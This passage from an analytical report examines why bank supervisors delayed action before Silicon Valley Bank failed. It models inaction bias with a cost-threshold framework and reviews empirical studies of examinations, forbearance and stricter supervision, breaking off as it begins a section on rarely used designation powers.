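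Supervisors responded even more mildly to interest rate risk. A bank can measure this risk by estimating how a change in rates would affect either its income over the next year or the present value of its assets minus its liabilities. The second measure captures the losses on long-term bonds. Silicon Valley Bank had breached its own limit on that measure on and off since 2017. Examiners saw problems in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but raised them only in written advisories or spoken remarks, which rank below a finding.

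Supervisors could have taken the stronger step of issuing an urgent finding, which the reviewers thought the weak controls deserved. But a single examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk, the bond portfolio and sometimes liquidity. The bank's satisfactory rating also made a deeper examination less likely, because supervisors spent more time on areas with poor ratings.

Supervisors also abandoned a stronger measure. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, the usual informal enforcement action, about its information technology. They then dropped it because they felt that policymakers at the time would not pursue it.

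### A new team and a postponed rating

In February 2021 the parent company passed $100 billion in assets and moved to the portfolio for large banks, which brought stricter standards and a bigger supervisory team. The regional examiners kept responsibility until July so that they could finish their annual ratings. In August the new team began its first major examination, which covered liquidity.

Federal Reserve supervisors found basic weaknesses in almost every area they examined, many of which violated guidance that applied to banks of every size. On November 2, 2021, they sent the bank six findings, two of them urgent. The bank's stress test, a simulation of heavy withdrawals, relied on comparisons with banks unlike it and assumed that trouble would build gradually rather than all at once. Its emergency funding plan relied on unrealistic sources of cash that the bank had not tested enough.

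According to the reviewers, the six findings would have supported a "deficient" rating for liquidity. The team also considered lowering the rating for governance and controls. But the regional team had rated the company satisfactory only months before, and staff questioned whether it was reasonable to reverse that so soon, so they decided to gather more evidence. Board staff in Washington gave them a waiver to postpone the 2021 ratings, and the bank received no new rating until August 2022.

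### Findings, a downgrade and an unfinished agreement

In January 2022 the bank told supervisors that it planned to change an assumption in its interest-rate model so that deposits would appear to stay longer. In such a model, long-lasting deposits offset long-term bonds. When the bank made the change in April, its measured risk fell even though it had sold no bonds to reduce it. In March the bank had also begun to remove the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, and by July it had removed them all.

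Also in April, the bank showed supervisors its own list of gaps in its interest-rate controls. The supervisors recorded no concerns and left their plans unchanged. They had discussed fully examining interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed this until the third quarter of 2023 to concentrate on governance and liquidity.

On May 31, 2022, supervisors sent the bank three urgent findings from the governance examination: its directors did not oversee risk adequately, its risk-management program did not work, and its internal auditors did not challenge managers enough. Executives' bonuses had little or no link to risk. The chief risk officer had left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December.

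The reviewers thought the problems were serious enough to justify an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its controls. Supervisors could also have cited the bank for not having a qualified chief risk officer, as the rules require of large banks, but they decided against it because the bank was actively looking for one. More generally, they treated good profits and signs of progress as offsetting the remaining weaknesses.

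From July 1, a regulation required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of its own stress test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Supervisors accepted managers' description of the gap as "operational", meaning the bank had not arranged enough ways of turning its bonds into cash quickly. The reviewers considered the shortfall an apparent violation that called for an urgent finding and an immediate order to raise liquidity. Instead, the supervisors' August ratings letter called the bank's buffer sufficient. In October managers changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the measured need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew of the change and planned to examine it in 2023.

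That August 17 letter contained the first downgrade of the bank or its parent since at least 2017. Supervisors rated the parent's governance and controls "Deficient-1", the second-lowest of four grades, and lowered the bank's management and overall ratings from 2 to 3. The liquidity rating went from 1 to 2, which was still satisfactory. A "Deficient-1" creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action, so officials in San Francisco and the California regulator began to prepare a memorandum of understanding. They and two groups of staff in Washington all had a say in the text, and they considered waiting for upcoming examinations that might add to it. After more than seven months of work, they had not delivered the memorandum.

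Supervisors issued their only finding on interest-rate risk on November 15, 2022, after the bank's income fell, though its model had predicted a rise. They planned to lower the related rating to 3, but the bank failed before they sent the letter. On December 1 the team warned senior officials in San Francisco and Washington that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that the bank could take large losses if it had to sell bonds to pay them.

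In January 2023 the committee overseeing large-bank supervision agreed to leave the governance rating at "Deficient-1" and noted that the liquidity rating could go up or down, depending on deposits. The reviewers thought supervisors should by then have considered the lowest grade, "Deficient-2". On February 14, staff used the bank as an example when they briefed the Board of Governors on rising interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the briefing was informational, and its proposed next steps included staff training and industry outreach.

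Supervisors therefore paid less attention to the risks that caused the bank to fail than the count of 31 open findings suggests. In the Federal Reserve's published list, at least a dozen findings are about technology and data security, six are about liquidity, and three are about the May 2022 governance problems. Only one is about interest-rate risk, and it was less than four months old when the bank failed.

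### Four explanations for the delay

The reviewers' first explanation is that supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank was. A standard measure for regional banks counted its large uninsured accounts as stable funding. The inspector general found that supervisors, like the bank's managers, seemed to assume that loyalty would keep these customers at the bank. But other Federal Reserve staff had seen part of the danger. In June 2022 they listed the banks with the largest unrealized bond losses relative to capital. Silicon Valley Bank was on the list and was bigger than any bank ranked above it. The reviewers could not tell how much such reports influenced the bank's supervisors.

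This explanation fits interest-rate risk better than governance or liquidity planning. Supervisors looked only briefly at interest-rate risk and then postponed the examination that might have shown how serious it was. They had described the governance and liquidity problems in their own letters but failed to escalate them.

The slow handling of the bank's move between supervisory portfolios also caused delay. The Federal Reserve had no defined plan for such transfers, and staff described a "cliff effect" when a bank crossed the threshold for large-bank supervision. San Francisco's supervisors had been reluctant to prepare the bank early because senior officials in Washington did not want them to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks. The Board had also raised the threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018, which kept the bank under the lighter program for at least three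 more years. Staff hours spent on the bank fell between 2017 and 2019 while it grew. These factors help explain why supervisors issued the liquidity findings only in late 2021, but they explain less of the delay in the following year.

The search for consensus and more evidence better explains the failure to escalate in 2022. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to set ratings, but it sought agreement from Board staff in Washington, who also had to approve enforcement action against any bank with more than $100 billion in assets. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog highlights the reviewers' comment that supervisors thought they needed "ironclad assessments" of what had already gone wrong.

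The Board staff who took part in decisions about Silicon Valley Bank also graded San Francisco's supervision every year. For 2022, they rated its large-bank program "Strong" and praised the Silicon Valley Bank team. The reviewers warned that this double role might lead San Francisco to defer to the Board. The people best placed to notice the delay were also judging decisions they had taken part in.

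The reviewers' most disputed explanation is that supervisory practice changed under Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair for supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher burden of proof and to show that they had given firms due process. No written policy required this, but staff said the pressure led them to collect more evidence than before and sometimes to take no action.

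The reviewers admitted that the policy's effect on Silicon Valley Bank was hard to judge. Supervisors interviewed after a failure have a reason to blame signals from above, although the technology agreement they dropped in 2021 is a concrete example. The policy explanation is weaker for the final months. Quarles's term as vice chair ended in October 2021, and Barr took over in July 2022, shortly before work began on the agreement that supervisors never delivered. Staff may have remained cautious after the leadership changed, but they might also have been cautious before Quarles arrived.

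### The inspector general, GAO and Signature Bank

The law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Federal Reserve's inspector general published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in September 2023 that agreed with much of Barr's account. The review found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and that the bank's transfer between supervisory portfolios had been ineffective. The reasons included the looser framework after 2018, too few examiners, their lack of experience with large banks, and a pause in examinations during the pandemic.

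But the inspector general put more weight on interest rates. Large-bank supervisors tended to focus on how a bank managed its risks, and they had not looked closely enough at how rising rates were affecting Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. The Federal Reserve accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for guidance telling staff to assess financial indicators and future risks as well as management processes.

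In March 2024, GAO found that the Federal Reserve's instructions were often unclear about when examiners should move to a stronger measure, and it recommended more specific instructions. It also asked Congress to consider triggers based on warning signs other than capital. In November 2024, it reported weaknesses in the escalation process at both the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Without a written standard for when a neglected finding should lead to an enforcement action, examiners have to win agreement to escalate in each case, and the consensus-seeking in San Francisco made that slow.

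Signature Bank of New York, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, is a useful comparison because its main federal supervisor was the FDIC. It did not belong to the Federal Reserve System, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*. It too had grown fast without adequate risk management and relied heavily on uninsured deposits. The FDIC conceded in its review that it could have escalated sooner, and said a shortage of examiners had affected its work. Neither the division of authority between San Francisco and Washington nor the Federal Reserve's badly planned transfer can account for that delay.

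### Loose rules or poor execution?

Barr's review attributes the failure partly to a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for many banks, and to how the Federal Reserve applied it in 2019. These changes lowered the bank's capital and liquidity requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, endorsed Barr's recommendations.

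Michelle Bowman, another member of the Board, objected in June 2023 that the review was "the product of one board member" and that her colleagues had not seen it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. In October she again called for an outside review, saying that the internal reviews had not reached entirely consistent conclusions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023).

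Others argued that supervisors had enough power but used it on the wrong things. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examinations had come to look like management consulting, and that examiners needed to use their "already-considerable" tools on core financial risks. The makeup of the 31 findings partly supports this argument. But the liquidity and governance findings did concern core risks, and the bank's emergency funding plan was still inadequate 16 months after supervisors criticized it.

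Bowman, who had become vice chair for supervision, got her outside review in 2026, when the Federal Reserve hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to lead it. The Fed's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope, and says the new one is "not about assigning blame". Bowman had already reached a broad conclusion when she announced the hiring in March, calling the episode "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*).

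Democratic senators objected from the start. Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders feared an attempt to "shift blame" away from the loosening Bowman had voted for, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* (2026). A June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised Starling's apparent ties to Quarles, whose policies the firm had to assess as part of its review. A July letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to consider whether a further review was wasteful. It said Starling had reportedly sought two extensions and better contract terms.

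Stephen Scott, the investigator on the review, said it focused on "facts, not politics". Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, reports that observers were less sure, and that for many the biggest question was still who bore the blame.

By early December 2026, Starling had published two of four planned reports. *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the first findings on September 18. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the first report mainly assessed three earlier government reviews. It blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Warren then asked who had given selected outside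 experts early access to the report. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) replied that the Board's own decisions had allowed the conditions for the failure.

The second report came out on November 30 and drew on interviews with current and former officials. According to a Chinese news summary, CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), it found that supervisors had known of major weaknesses months before the failure but had not resolved the central problem of interest-rate risk. Starling described the operational problems as persistent and not confined to particular officials or policies. It planned to finish its reports in early 2027, with outside experts' assessments and policy recommendations to follow. Bowman was already citing the review to support her restructuring of supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision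 overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

Both officials who commissioned these reviews had a stake in the findings. Barr was in charge of supervision during the bank's last eight months, and his review gives a large role to policies he inherited. Bowman voted for the looser rules, and her contractor has so far played them down. Their agreement that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses and did not act forcefully enough is more convincing as a result. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports Bowman's view that supervisors knew of the weaknesses at least nine months before the bank failed.

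### Would earlier escalation have stopped the run?

By the autumn of 2022, supervisors had few safe options. The bank had removed its hedges, and its bonds had already lost much of their value. If supervisors had ordered it to raise cash by selling the bonds, it would have had to report losses like the one that helped set off the run in March 2023. A public enforcement order might also have frightened uninsured depositors.

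The reviewers thought stronger emergency borrowing arrangements would probably not have saved the bank either, though they could have made its failure more orderly. The bank's 30-day shortfall in August was about $18 billion, but customers tried to withdraw about $142 billion in two days.

Supervisors had a better chance to intervene in 2021 and early 2022, before interest rates had risen far. They could have pressed the bank to slow its growth, buy shorter-term bonds and keep its hedges. Smaller losses might have spared it the emergency share sale that alarmed its customers. But the bank would still have depended on a close network of uninsured depositors, so a run would have remained possible.

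Acting faster would not have been enough, because supervisors also had to demand the right changes. The memorandum they were drafting when the bank failed covered oversight by directors and managers, risk management, information technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit. Its list of programs to fix did not name interest-rate risk.

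## Why supervisors wait, and when waiting is right

Thrift regulators waited for interest rates to fall, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors waited for more evidence. Either can be a good reason to wait. Whether a delay is a mistake depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it could do, and how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. A short calculation combines the three into a threshold for acting, and also explains how officials can see a danger clearly, respond sensibly to their own incentives, and still wait far too long.

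### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a danger is real. Let L be the loss to society if the danger is real and officials ignore it, and let C be the cost to society if they act and the danger is not real. Assume for now that officials decide only once and that acting prevents the whole loss.

Doing nothing then costs society pL on average, and acting costs (1 − p)C. Officials should act when

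pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If L is 100 and C is 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 percent. Officials who acted at that threshold would be wrong ten times out of eleven, but a missed risk does ten times as much harm as a needless action. If L were 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 1 percent.

Officials do not bear these costs in full. Let a be the share of L that an official personally feels, whether as blame, a lost promotion or a bad conscience, and let b be the share of C. The official compares paL with (1 − p)bC, and so acts when

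p > bC / (bC + aL).

Suppose the official bears a tenth of the loss from a missed risk (a = 0.1) but the whole cost of a needless action (b = 1). The threshold for acting rises from 9 percent to 50 percent, and inaction bias is the gap between the two. At a probability of 30 percent, the expected loss to society is 30 if the official waits and 7 if the official acts. The official's own expected loss is 3 from waiting and 7 from acting, so the official waits.

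| Share of L felt (a) | Share of C felt (b) | Official acts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so an official who feels very little of either cost still picks the right threshold if the two shares are equal. The bias can also run the other way, as in the last row, which fits an overcautious drug regulator. Whether officials do too little therefore depends on what determines a and b in practice.

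### Reputation, careers and elections

In Boot and Thakor's (1993) model, the public does not know how well a supervisor monitors banks. Closing a bank suggests that it went bad on the supervisor's watch, so a supervisor who cares about reputation delays the closure. Morrison and White (2011) write in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* that in this model the supervisor's concern is purely selfish and forbearance is never the best policy for society.

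The official suffers this kind of embarrassment even when the danger is real, so it weighs against acting in every case. If it counts as 2 on the scale used above, the threshold for acting rises from 50 to 60 percent. If it counts as more than 10, the official will not act even when the danger is certain.

A bank that fails later may embarrass its supervisor more than an early closure would, but by then somebody else may be in charge. Edward Kane, the early critic of thrift forbearance, stressed that officials serve short terms while losses can take years to surface. The decision on Lincoln Savings, for example, passed from one Bank Board chairman to the next. Suppose an official would feel 40 percent of a loss that surfaced during their term, and the chance of that happening is one in four. The official's a is then 0.1. Kane blamed the system's incentives more than the individuals who followed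 them, though he also thought officials had a moral duty to resist.

Elected governments face similar incentives. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s, about a quarter of which failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its license before an election than after one. The danger a bank poses does not depend on the electoral calendar, so this pattern is unusually direct evidence that something other than p, L and C affected the timing.

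In 2011 Brown and Dinç found that governments were also less likely to close a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak. This result is harder to interpret, because closing a bank may do more damage in a weak system. The effect remained after they controlled for such spillovers, and it was stronger where the government had a large budget deficit. That suggests some governments were avoiding the cost of closing banks, as American officials did when they left the thrift insurer short of money. But ministers in emerging economies had more direct control over closures than American politicians usually have, so the effects may not be the same size in the United States.

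American state-chartered banks allow a closer comparison, because state and federal examiners take turns examining many of them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks. A likely reason, which Tomy (2026) gives in a discussion of later research, is that state examiners may care more about credit and jobs in their own state. Under the decision rule, a state agency feels much of C, because local borrowers lose a lender, but little of L, because a national insurance fund pays for the failure.

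Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. That counts against one common version of the career explanation, though not against Kane's point about short terms in office.

### Blame for acts and omissions

Many people think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease.

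For an official with the same instinct, b would be larger than a even with no career at stake. But the evidence is indirect. Participants answered hypothetical questions about children, and other psychologists, including Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, have disputed how the vaccination studies measured the bias. Supervisors also have a professional duty to step in, which may make an omission feel more like a wrong.

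American law has a similar asymmetry. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that agencies must choose how to spend limited resources, and that when an agency declines to act, it does not use coercive power over anyone's liberty or property.

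Congress can overcome the presumption by writing guidelines for how an agency must use its enforcement powers. The Court left open what should happen if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal responsibilities.

A bank can contest a formal order in court, so the agency has to build a record that will survive a challenge, and it may lose in public. The taxpayers who would pay for a missed risk can rarely sue over a failure to act, although some laws allow it. Officials therefore feel more of C than they otherwise would, without an equivalent increase in their share of L.

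Judicial review can still be justified, because without it officials might ignore the harm they do to firms, and b could fall too low. Internal procedures can also make it harder for supervisors to act, as the search for consensus did at the Federal Reserve before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

### When new information is worth the delay

The basic rule treats the decision as final, but an official who waits this year can still act next year, while closing a bank is very hard to undo. *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* cites studies by Demirgüç-Kunt (1991) and by Fries, Mella-Barral and Perraudin (1997) that explain forbearance in these terms. Keeping the option to take an irreversible step later has some value.

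That value can be estimated with two more quantities. Let D be the extra loss that a year's delay causes if the danger is real, and let q be the chance that the year brings a conclusive answer. Waiting costs pD on average. In return, it may reveal a false alarm in time to avoid a needless action. If the official would otherwise act, waiting is right when

q(1 − p)C > pD.

Suppose a bank has a 30 percent chance of being a real danger, and C is still 10. If a year's delay adds 5 to the loss, waiting raises the expected loss by 1.5, while a certain answer would be worth 7. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting that answer is above about 21 percent. But if the delay adds 60, because the bank can gamble with insured deposits in the meantime, waiting raises the expected loss by 18, which is more than even a certain answer would be worth.

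An official can therefore be right to wait well above the 9 percent threshold, but only if they have a realistic prospect of learning something and the damage stays small until they do.

Kocherlakota and Shim (2007), in *Forbearance and Prompt Corrective Action*, reached a related result by asking which policy a regulator should adopt in advance. In their model, entrepreneurs pledge collateral, borrow from banks and invest in long-term projects. If the collateral's value collapses, an entrepreneur can abandon the loan and take the project, losing only the worthless collateral. They found that the best policy includes forbearance if a collapse in collateral values is sufficiently unlikely at the outset, but that regulators should close problem banks promptly if a collapse is likely enough.

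The probability in this result is the probability before any collapse has happened. A regulator who follows the result decides in advance how to treat banks after a rare shock, instead of seeing the losses and then hoping for a recovery. The result gives little support to forbearance for lenders that concentrate on risky property, because a collapse there is foreseeable.

### Contagion through the supervisor's reputation

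Officials often say that closing one bank could start a panic at others. Morrison and White show how this could happen even if the banks have not lent to each other and hold unrelated assets, because in their model the banks share a regulator.

The regulator licenses two banks, one after the other. It tries to pick sound ones, but its screening method may be either usually right or no better than a coin toss, and nobody, including the regulator, knows which. There is no deposit insurance, so depositors put money in the second bank only if they have enough confidence in the regulator. Partway through the first bank's life, an audit may show the regulator, and no one else, that the bank is unsound.

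If the regulator closes that bank, depositors learn for certain that the regulator licensed an unsound bank. If the bank stays open and later fails, they learn less, because a sound bank can also fail through bad luck.

Suppose depositors think there is a 60 percent chance that the screening is good, and that good screening errs 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that half of all applicants are sound, and that sound banks succeed 90 percent of the time and unsound ones half the time. Depositors' confidence in the screening then falls to 23 percent after a closure, but only to 41 percent after a failure. If depositors will not use a bank when their confidence is below 35 percent, a closure destroys the second bank's business but a failure does not.

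Leaving the unsound bank open can then be right for society, but only if keeping the second bank is worth more than the money lost by not closing the first. A regulator with a strong reputation has no reason to forbear, since depositors will stay after a closure. A regulator with a very weak reputation should not forbear either, because the banks it licenses are not worth preserving. For a range of reputations in between, the second bank would survive only if the unsound bank happened to succeed, and Morrison and White prove that forbearance is never right in that range.

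The regulator also has to forbear in secret. Morrison and White point to the British bank Northern Rock, which suffered a run in 2007 when the Bank of England announced emergency support. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, later received secret loans and had no such run. These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, because the banks differed in other ways. But depositors who expect regulators to hide bad banks are less willing to use any bank. In some versions of the model, it is better to bind the regulator in advance not to forbear.

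History gives only limited support to fears of contagion. In a review of research on bank failures, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude that, before deposit insurance, runs commonly brought down insolvent banks but rarely strong ones. Strong banks usually survived because other banks helped them, owners put in more capital, someone publicly vouched for them, or they suspended withdrawals. A July 2026 post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, based on a database of more than 3,000 runs, likewise found that poor fundamentals explained both when runs happened and when they did serious damage.

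These findings make it harder to justify hiding a weak bank to protect sound ones. They do not refute Morrison and White's argument, because a public assurance helps only if depositors believe whoever gives it. But most American depositors are insured, so they have little reason to run when the bank supervisor looks incompetent. The argument applies better to banks with many uninsured depositors, such as Silicon Valley Bank.

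### Lost credit

When a supervisor makes a bank recognize losses, the bank reports less capital and can support fewer loans. In a recession, its customers may not find another lender, which raises C and the threshold that is right for society. If C rises from 10 to 40, that threshold rises from 9 to 29 percent. Some apparent inaction bias in a crisis may therefore be a correct response to higher costs.

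But not all lost lending harms society. A weak bank may keep lending to a borrower who cannot repay, to avoid admitting that the loan has gone bad. Economists call this evergreening. A supervisor who stops it reduces measured lending but frees money for better borrowers.

Stricter supervision can even increase lending. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2024) studied what happened when the government abolished the Bank Board's successor as thrift supervisor and moved its banks to stricter supervisors. Lending rose, mainly at well-capitalized banks and especially at those that changed their management practices after the move. These banks had room to improve, so the result is weaker evidence about banks already close to failure.

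### What 200,000 examinations show

Most of these arguments depend on facts that outsiders cannot normally see, because examination ratings are confidential. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) had access to the ratings for *Supervising Failing Banks*. Their data cover about 10,000 American banks from 2000 to 2023, with more than 200,000 examinations, more than 17,000 enforcement actions and around 550 failures. Two of the three economists work for Federal Reserve banks.

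The economists first asked whether supervisors see failures coming. In the last year before a failure, 70 percent of ratings were 5, the worst score, and only 7 percent were 1 or 2. They also calculated how often ratings would rank a bank that was about to fail as riskier than one that was not. One year ahead, ratings scored 96 percent, slightly better than the 94 percent for a model based on banks' published accounts, where a coin toss would score 50 percent.

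Ratings did much worse over longer periods. In predicting failure four to five years ahead, they scored 66 percent, compared with 78 percent for published accounts and 74 percent for loan growth alone. Over the five years before failure, just over half of the failing banks' ratings were still 1 or 2. In slides for a February 2026 conference, Correia and colleagues called ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

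Fast-growing banks account for part of this weakness. The banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail within the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than average. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook risks during a boom, as investors do. They also suggest that restricting a growing bank that later proves sound may be especially costly, economically and politically. In the decision rule, that would mean a high C, a high b, or both.

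Supervisors did respond once they had identified a bank as troubled. They examined failing banks every 177 days on average in the last year before failure, compared with every 415 days across all banks. Examiners also made banks correct their accounts. Failing banks' capital fell by about 9 percent of assets over their last five years, and about 4 percentage points of that decline appeared only when banks revised figures they had already reported, often after an examination. More than 80 percent of failing banks faced public enforcement action before they failed, compared with about 35 percent of surviving banks.

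Supervisors also usually chose when a failing bank closed. Of the 557 banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 closed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. Between 1865 and 1935, before federal deposit insurance, failures were spread evenly across the week, because owners or panicking depositors usually decided the timing.

These results count against the claim that supervisors generally fail to see trouble or do nothing about it. A bank rated 5 had about a 30 percent chance of failing within three years. Supervisors intervened in such banks, whereas an official with the illustrative stakes used earlier who waited for a 50 percent chance of failure would have left them alone.

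Tomy doubts that the ratings show much foresight by supervisors. Simple accounting formulas have long predicted bankruptcy a year ahead with about 95 percent accuracy, so predicting failure that far ahead is "a low bar". Supervisors might also assign a 5 only after failure has become obvious, partly to protect their reputations, and their enforcement actions might come too late. The ratings' weaker predictions over longer periods are consistent with that. Ratings did predict failure slightly better than published accounts one year ahead, but examiners had made those accounts more accurate by forcing corrections.

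### What stricter supervision did

The effect of strictness is hard to measure because supervisors are stricter with banks already in trouble. Correia and colleagues got around this by using the rotation between state and federal examiners. They studied state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets that were on a regular rotation before September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. If the state had done a bank's last examination, a stricter federal agency was likely to do the next one, just as the crisis broke.

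The order of the rotation did not depend on a bank's health. At the end of 2007, the banks due for a federal examination closely resembled those due for a state one in rating, size, capital, profits and bad loans. The difference in treatment lasted for years, as overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks that someone had already flagged. The gap in ratings did not close until 2014.

| Outcome | Effect of a federal examination early in the crisis | Sample average |
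|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement action by the end of 2013 | 5.7 percentage points more likely | 18% |
| Failure by the end of 2013 | 3.2 percentage points more likely | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to closure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Insurer's loss on a failed bank | 9.2 percentage points of assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Total lending, mid-2008 to end of 2013 | 5.8% lower | 14% growth |
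| Total lending, mid-2008 to end of 2018 | No detectable effect | 49% growth |

Banks under stricter supervision also recognized more losses and paid less in dividends, a difference of 1.4 percent of their pre-crisis assets. The effect on failures was about twice as large among banks exposed to the sharpest falls in house prices, where one would expect strictness to matter most.

The finding on bank failures is the most relevant to inaction bias. Similar banks faced the same crisis, and whether supervisors closed them depended partly on which agency's turn it was to examine them. Some banks that stayed open would have closed under the stricter agency's standards. The two agencies' examiners must have judged the danger differently or required different amounts of evidence before acting. The study cannot show whose threshold was closer to the right one.

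The estimate of the insurer's losses supports the claim that strictness makes failures cheaper, but it rests on only 116 failed banks and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Several things could explain the saving. Stricter supervisors kept more money in the banks by limiting dividends, and more accurate accounts may have made failed banks easier to sell. Faster closure also gave banks less time to gamble, but the economists estimate that this explains at most about a third of the saving.

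Stricter supervisors may also have closed banks that were healthier to begin with, which affects how to interpret the saving. The estimate measures the loss on each failed bank, not the insurer's total bill. If strictness roughly doubles the number of failures and cuts the loss on each by about two-fifths, the total bill up to 2013 does not fall. Strictness would save the insurer money overall only if enough of the banks that lenient supervisors left open failed later or at greater cost. The savings and loan crisis shows that this can happen, but the 2008 crisis may not have followed the same pattern.

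The harm to lending is better established, at least in the short run. Lending fell in every category, including business loans, which had fewer defaults than property loans. Banks also cut branches by 3 percent and staff by 2 percent. Correia and colleagues think that less evergreening explains some of the decline in lending, but that sound borrowers probably lost credit too. They found no detectable effect on lending by the end of 2018, but their estimates for that point were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

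The economists say they cannot tell whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient overall, and Tomy agrees. Most of the banks in the study were small, and most of the failures came from bad loans, so the results may not apply to a large bank that fails because interest rates rise.

The July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks* puts more weight on the role of accounting. According to its abstract, supervisors usually close banks on the basis of hard information about capital, but they help produce that information by making banks recognize losses. A lenient examiner can therefore leave a bank looking safe on paper, and officials who later rely on its reported capital will see no reason to act.

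### Telling justified waiting from bias

The condition for waiting, q(1 − p)C > pD, suggests that officials who hold back should be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and what could go wrong in the meantime. They can do this even though they will rarely know the exact values of q, p, C and D.

An official with a good reason to wait can name the missing information. In 1982, thrift regulators could say they were waiting to see what interest rates would do. Once bad loans had become the main problem, no single piece of news was likely to show whether the thrifts would recover. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a weaker reason to wait, because the interest-rate examination they postponed was the way to get the missing information.

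Officials should also limit the damage while they wait. A thrift that cannot grow, pay dividends or move into riskier loans has fewer ways to add to its losses, so D stays small. Because the FDIC limited the savings banks' growth, the case for waiting for lower interest rates was stronger for them than for the thrifts.

Officials who decide to wait should write down their reasons, and the condition under which they will stop waiting, before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can always find a new reason to continue. If they fear contagion, they can keep the record confidential and publish it once the danger has passed, which would preserve the secrecy that Morrison and White's argument requires. Officials who wait for a recovery should also act when it comes, which thrift regulators seldom did.

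When researchers have many cases to compare, they can check whether delay varies with factors unrelated to the danger, such as the date of an election or whose turn it is to examine the bank. Such a pattern is the strongest evidence of bias, but it doesn't establish much about any one decision, because an official who waits before an election may also have a good reason to wait.

The test does not apply to some delays. An agency that lacks the money to close a bank, or the legal authority to restrict it, is not showing bias by doing neither. But it can still use any weaker powers it has, such as limits on growth. Weak evidence should not excuse a delay if the agency chose not to look for more.

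The test also applies to officials who act too soon. If a conclusive answer is a month away and the firm can do little harm before then, imposing a costly order today is a mistake, even if the danger later turns out to be real.

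## Designation powers that are rarely or never used

Designating a firm, product or substance takes more initiative than supervising a bank already under an agency's authority, and it often meets resistance. The European Union acquired its power to designate AI models only recently, so older designation powers are better evidence of whether officials use them. Most of the bodies that hold these older powers have used them at least once, but some then stopped and others took years to start.

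### Four American designations, and none since 2014

Under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) "may determine" that a nonbank financial company needs Federal Reserve supervision. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists four designations, of three insurers and General Electric's lending arm.

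| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
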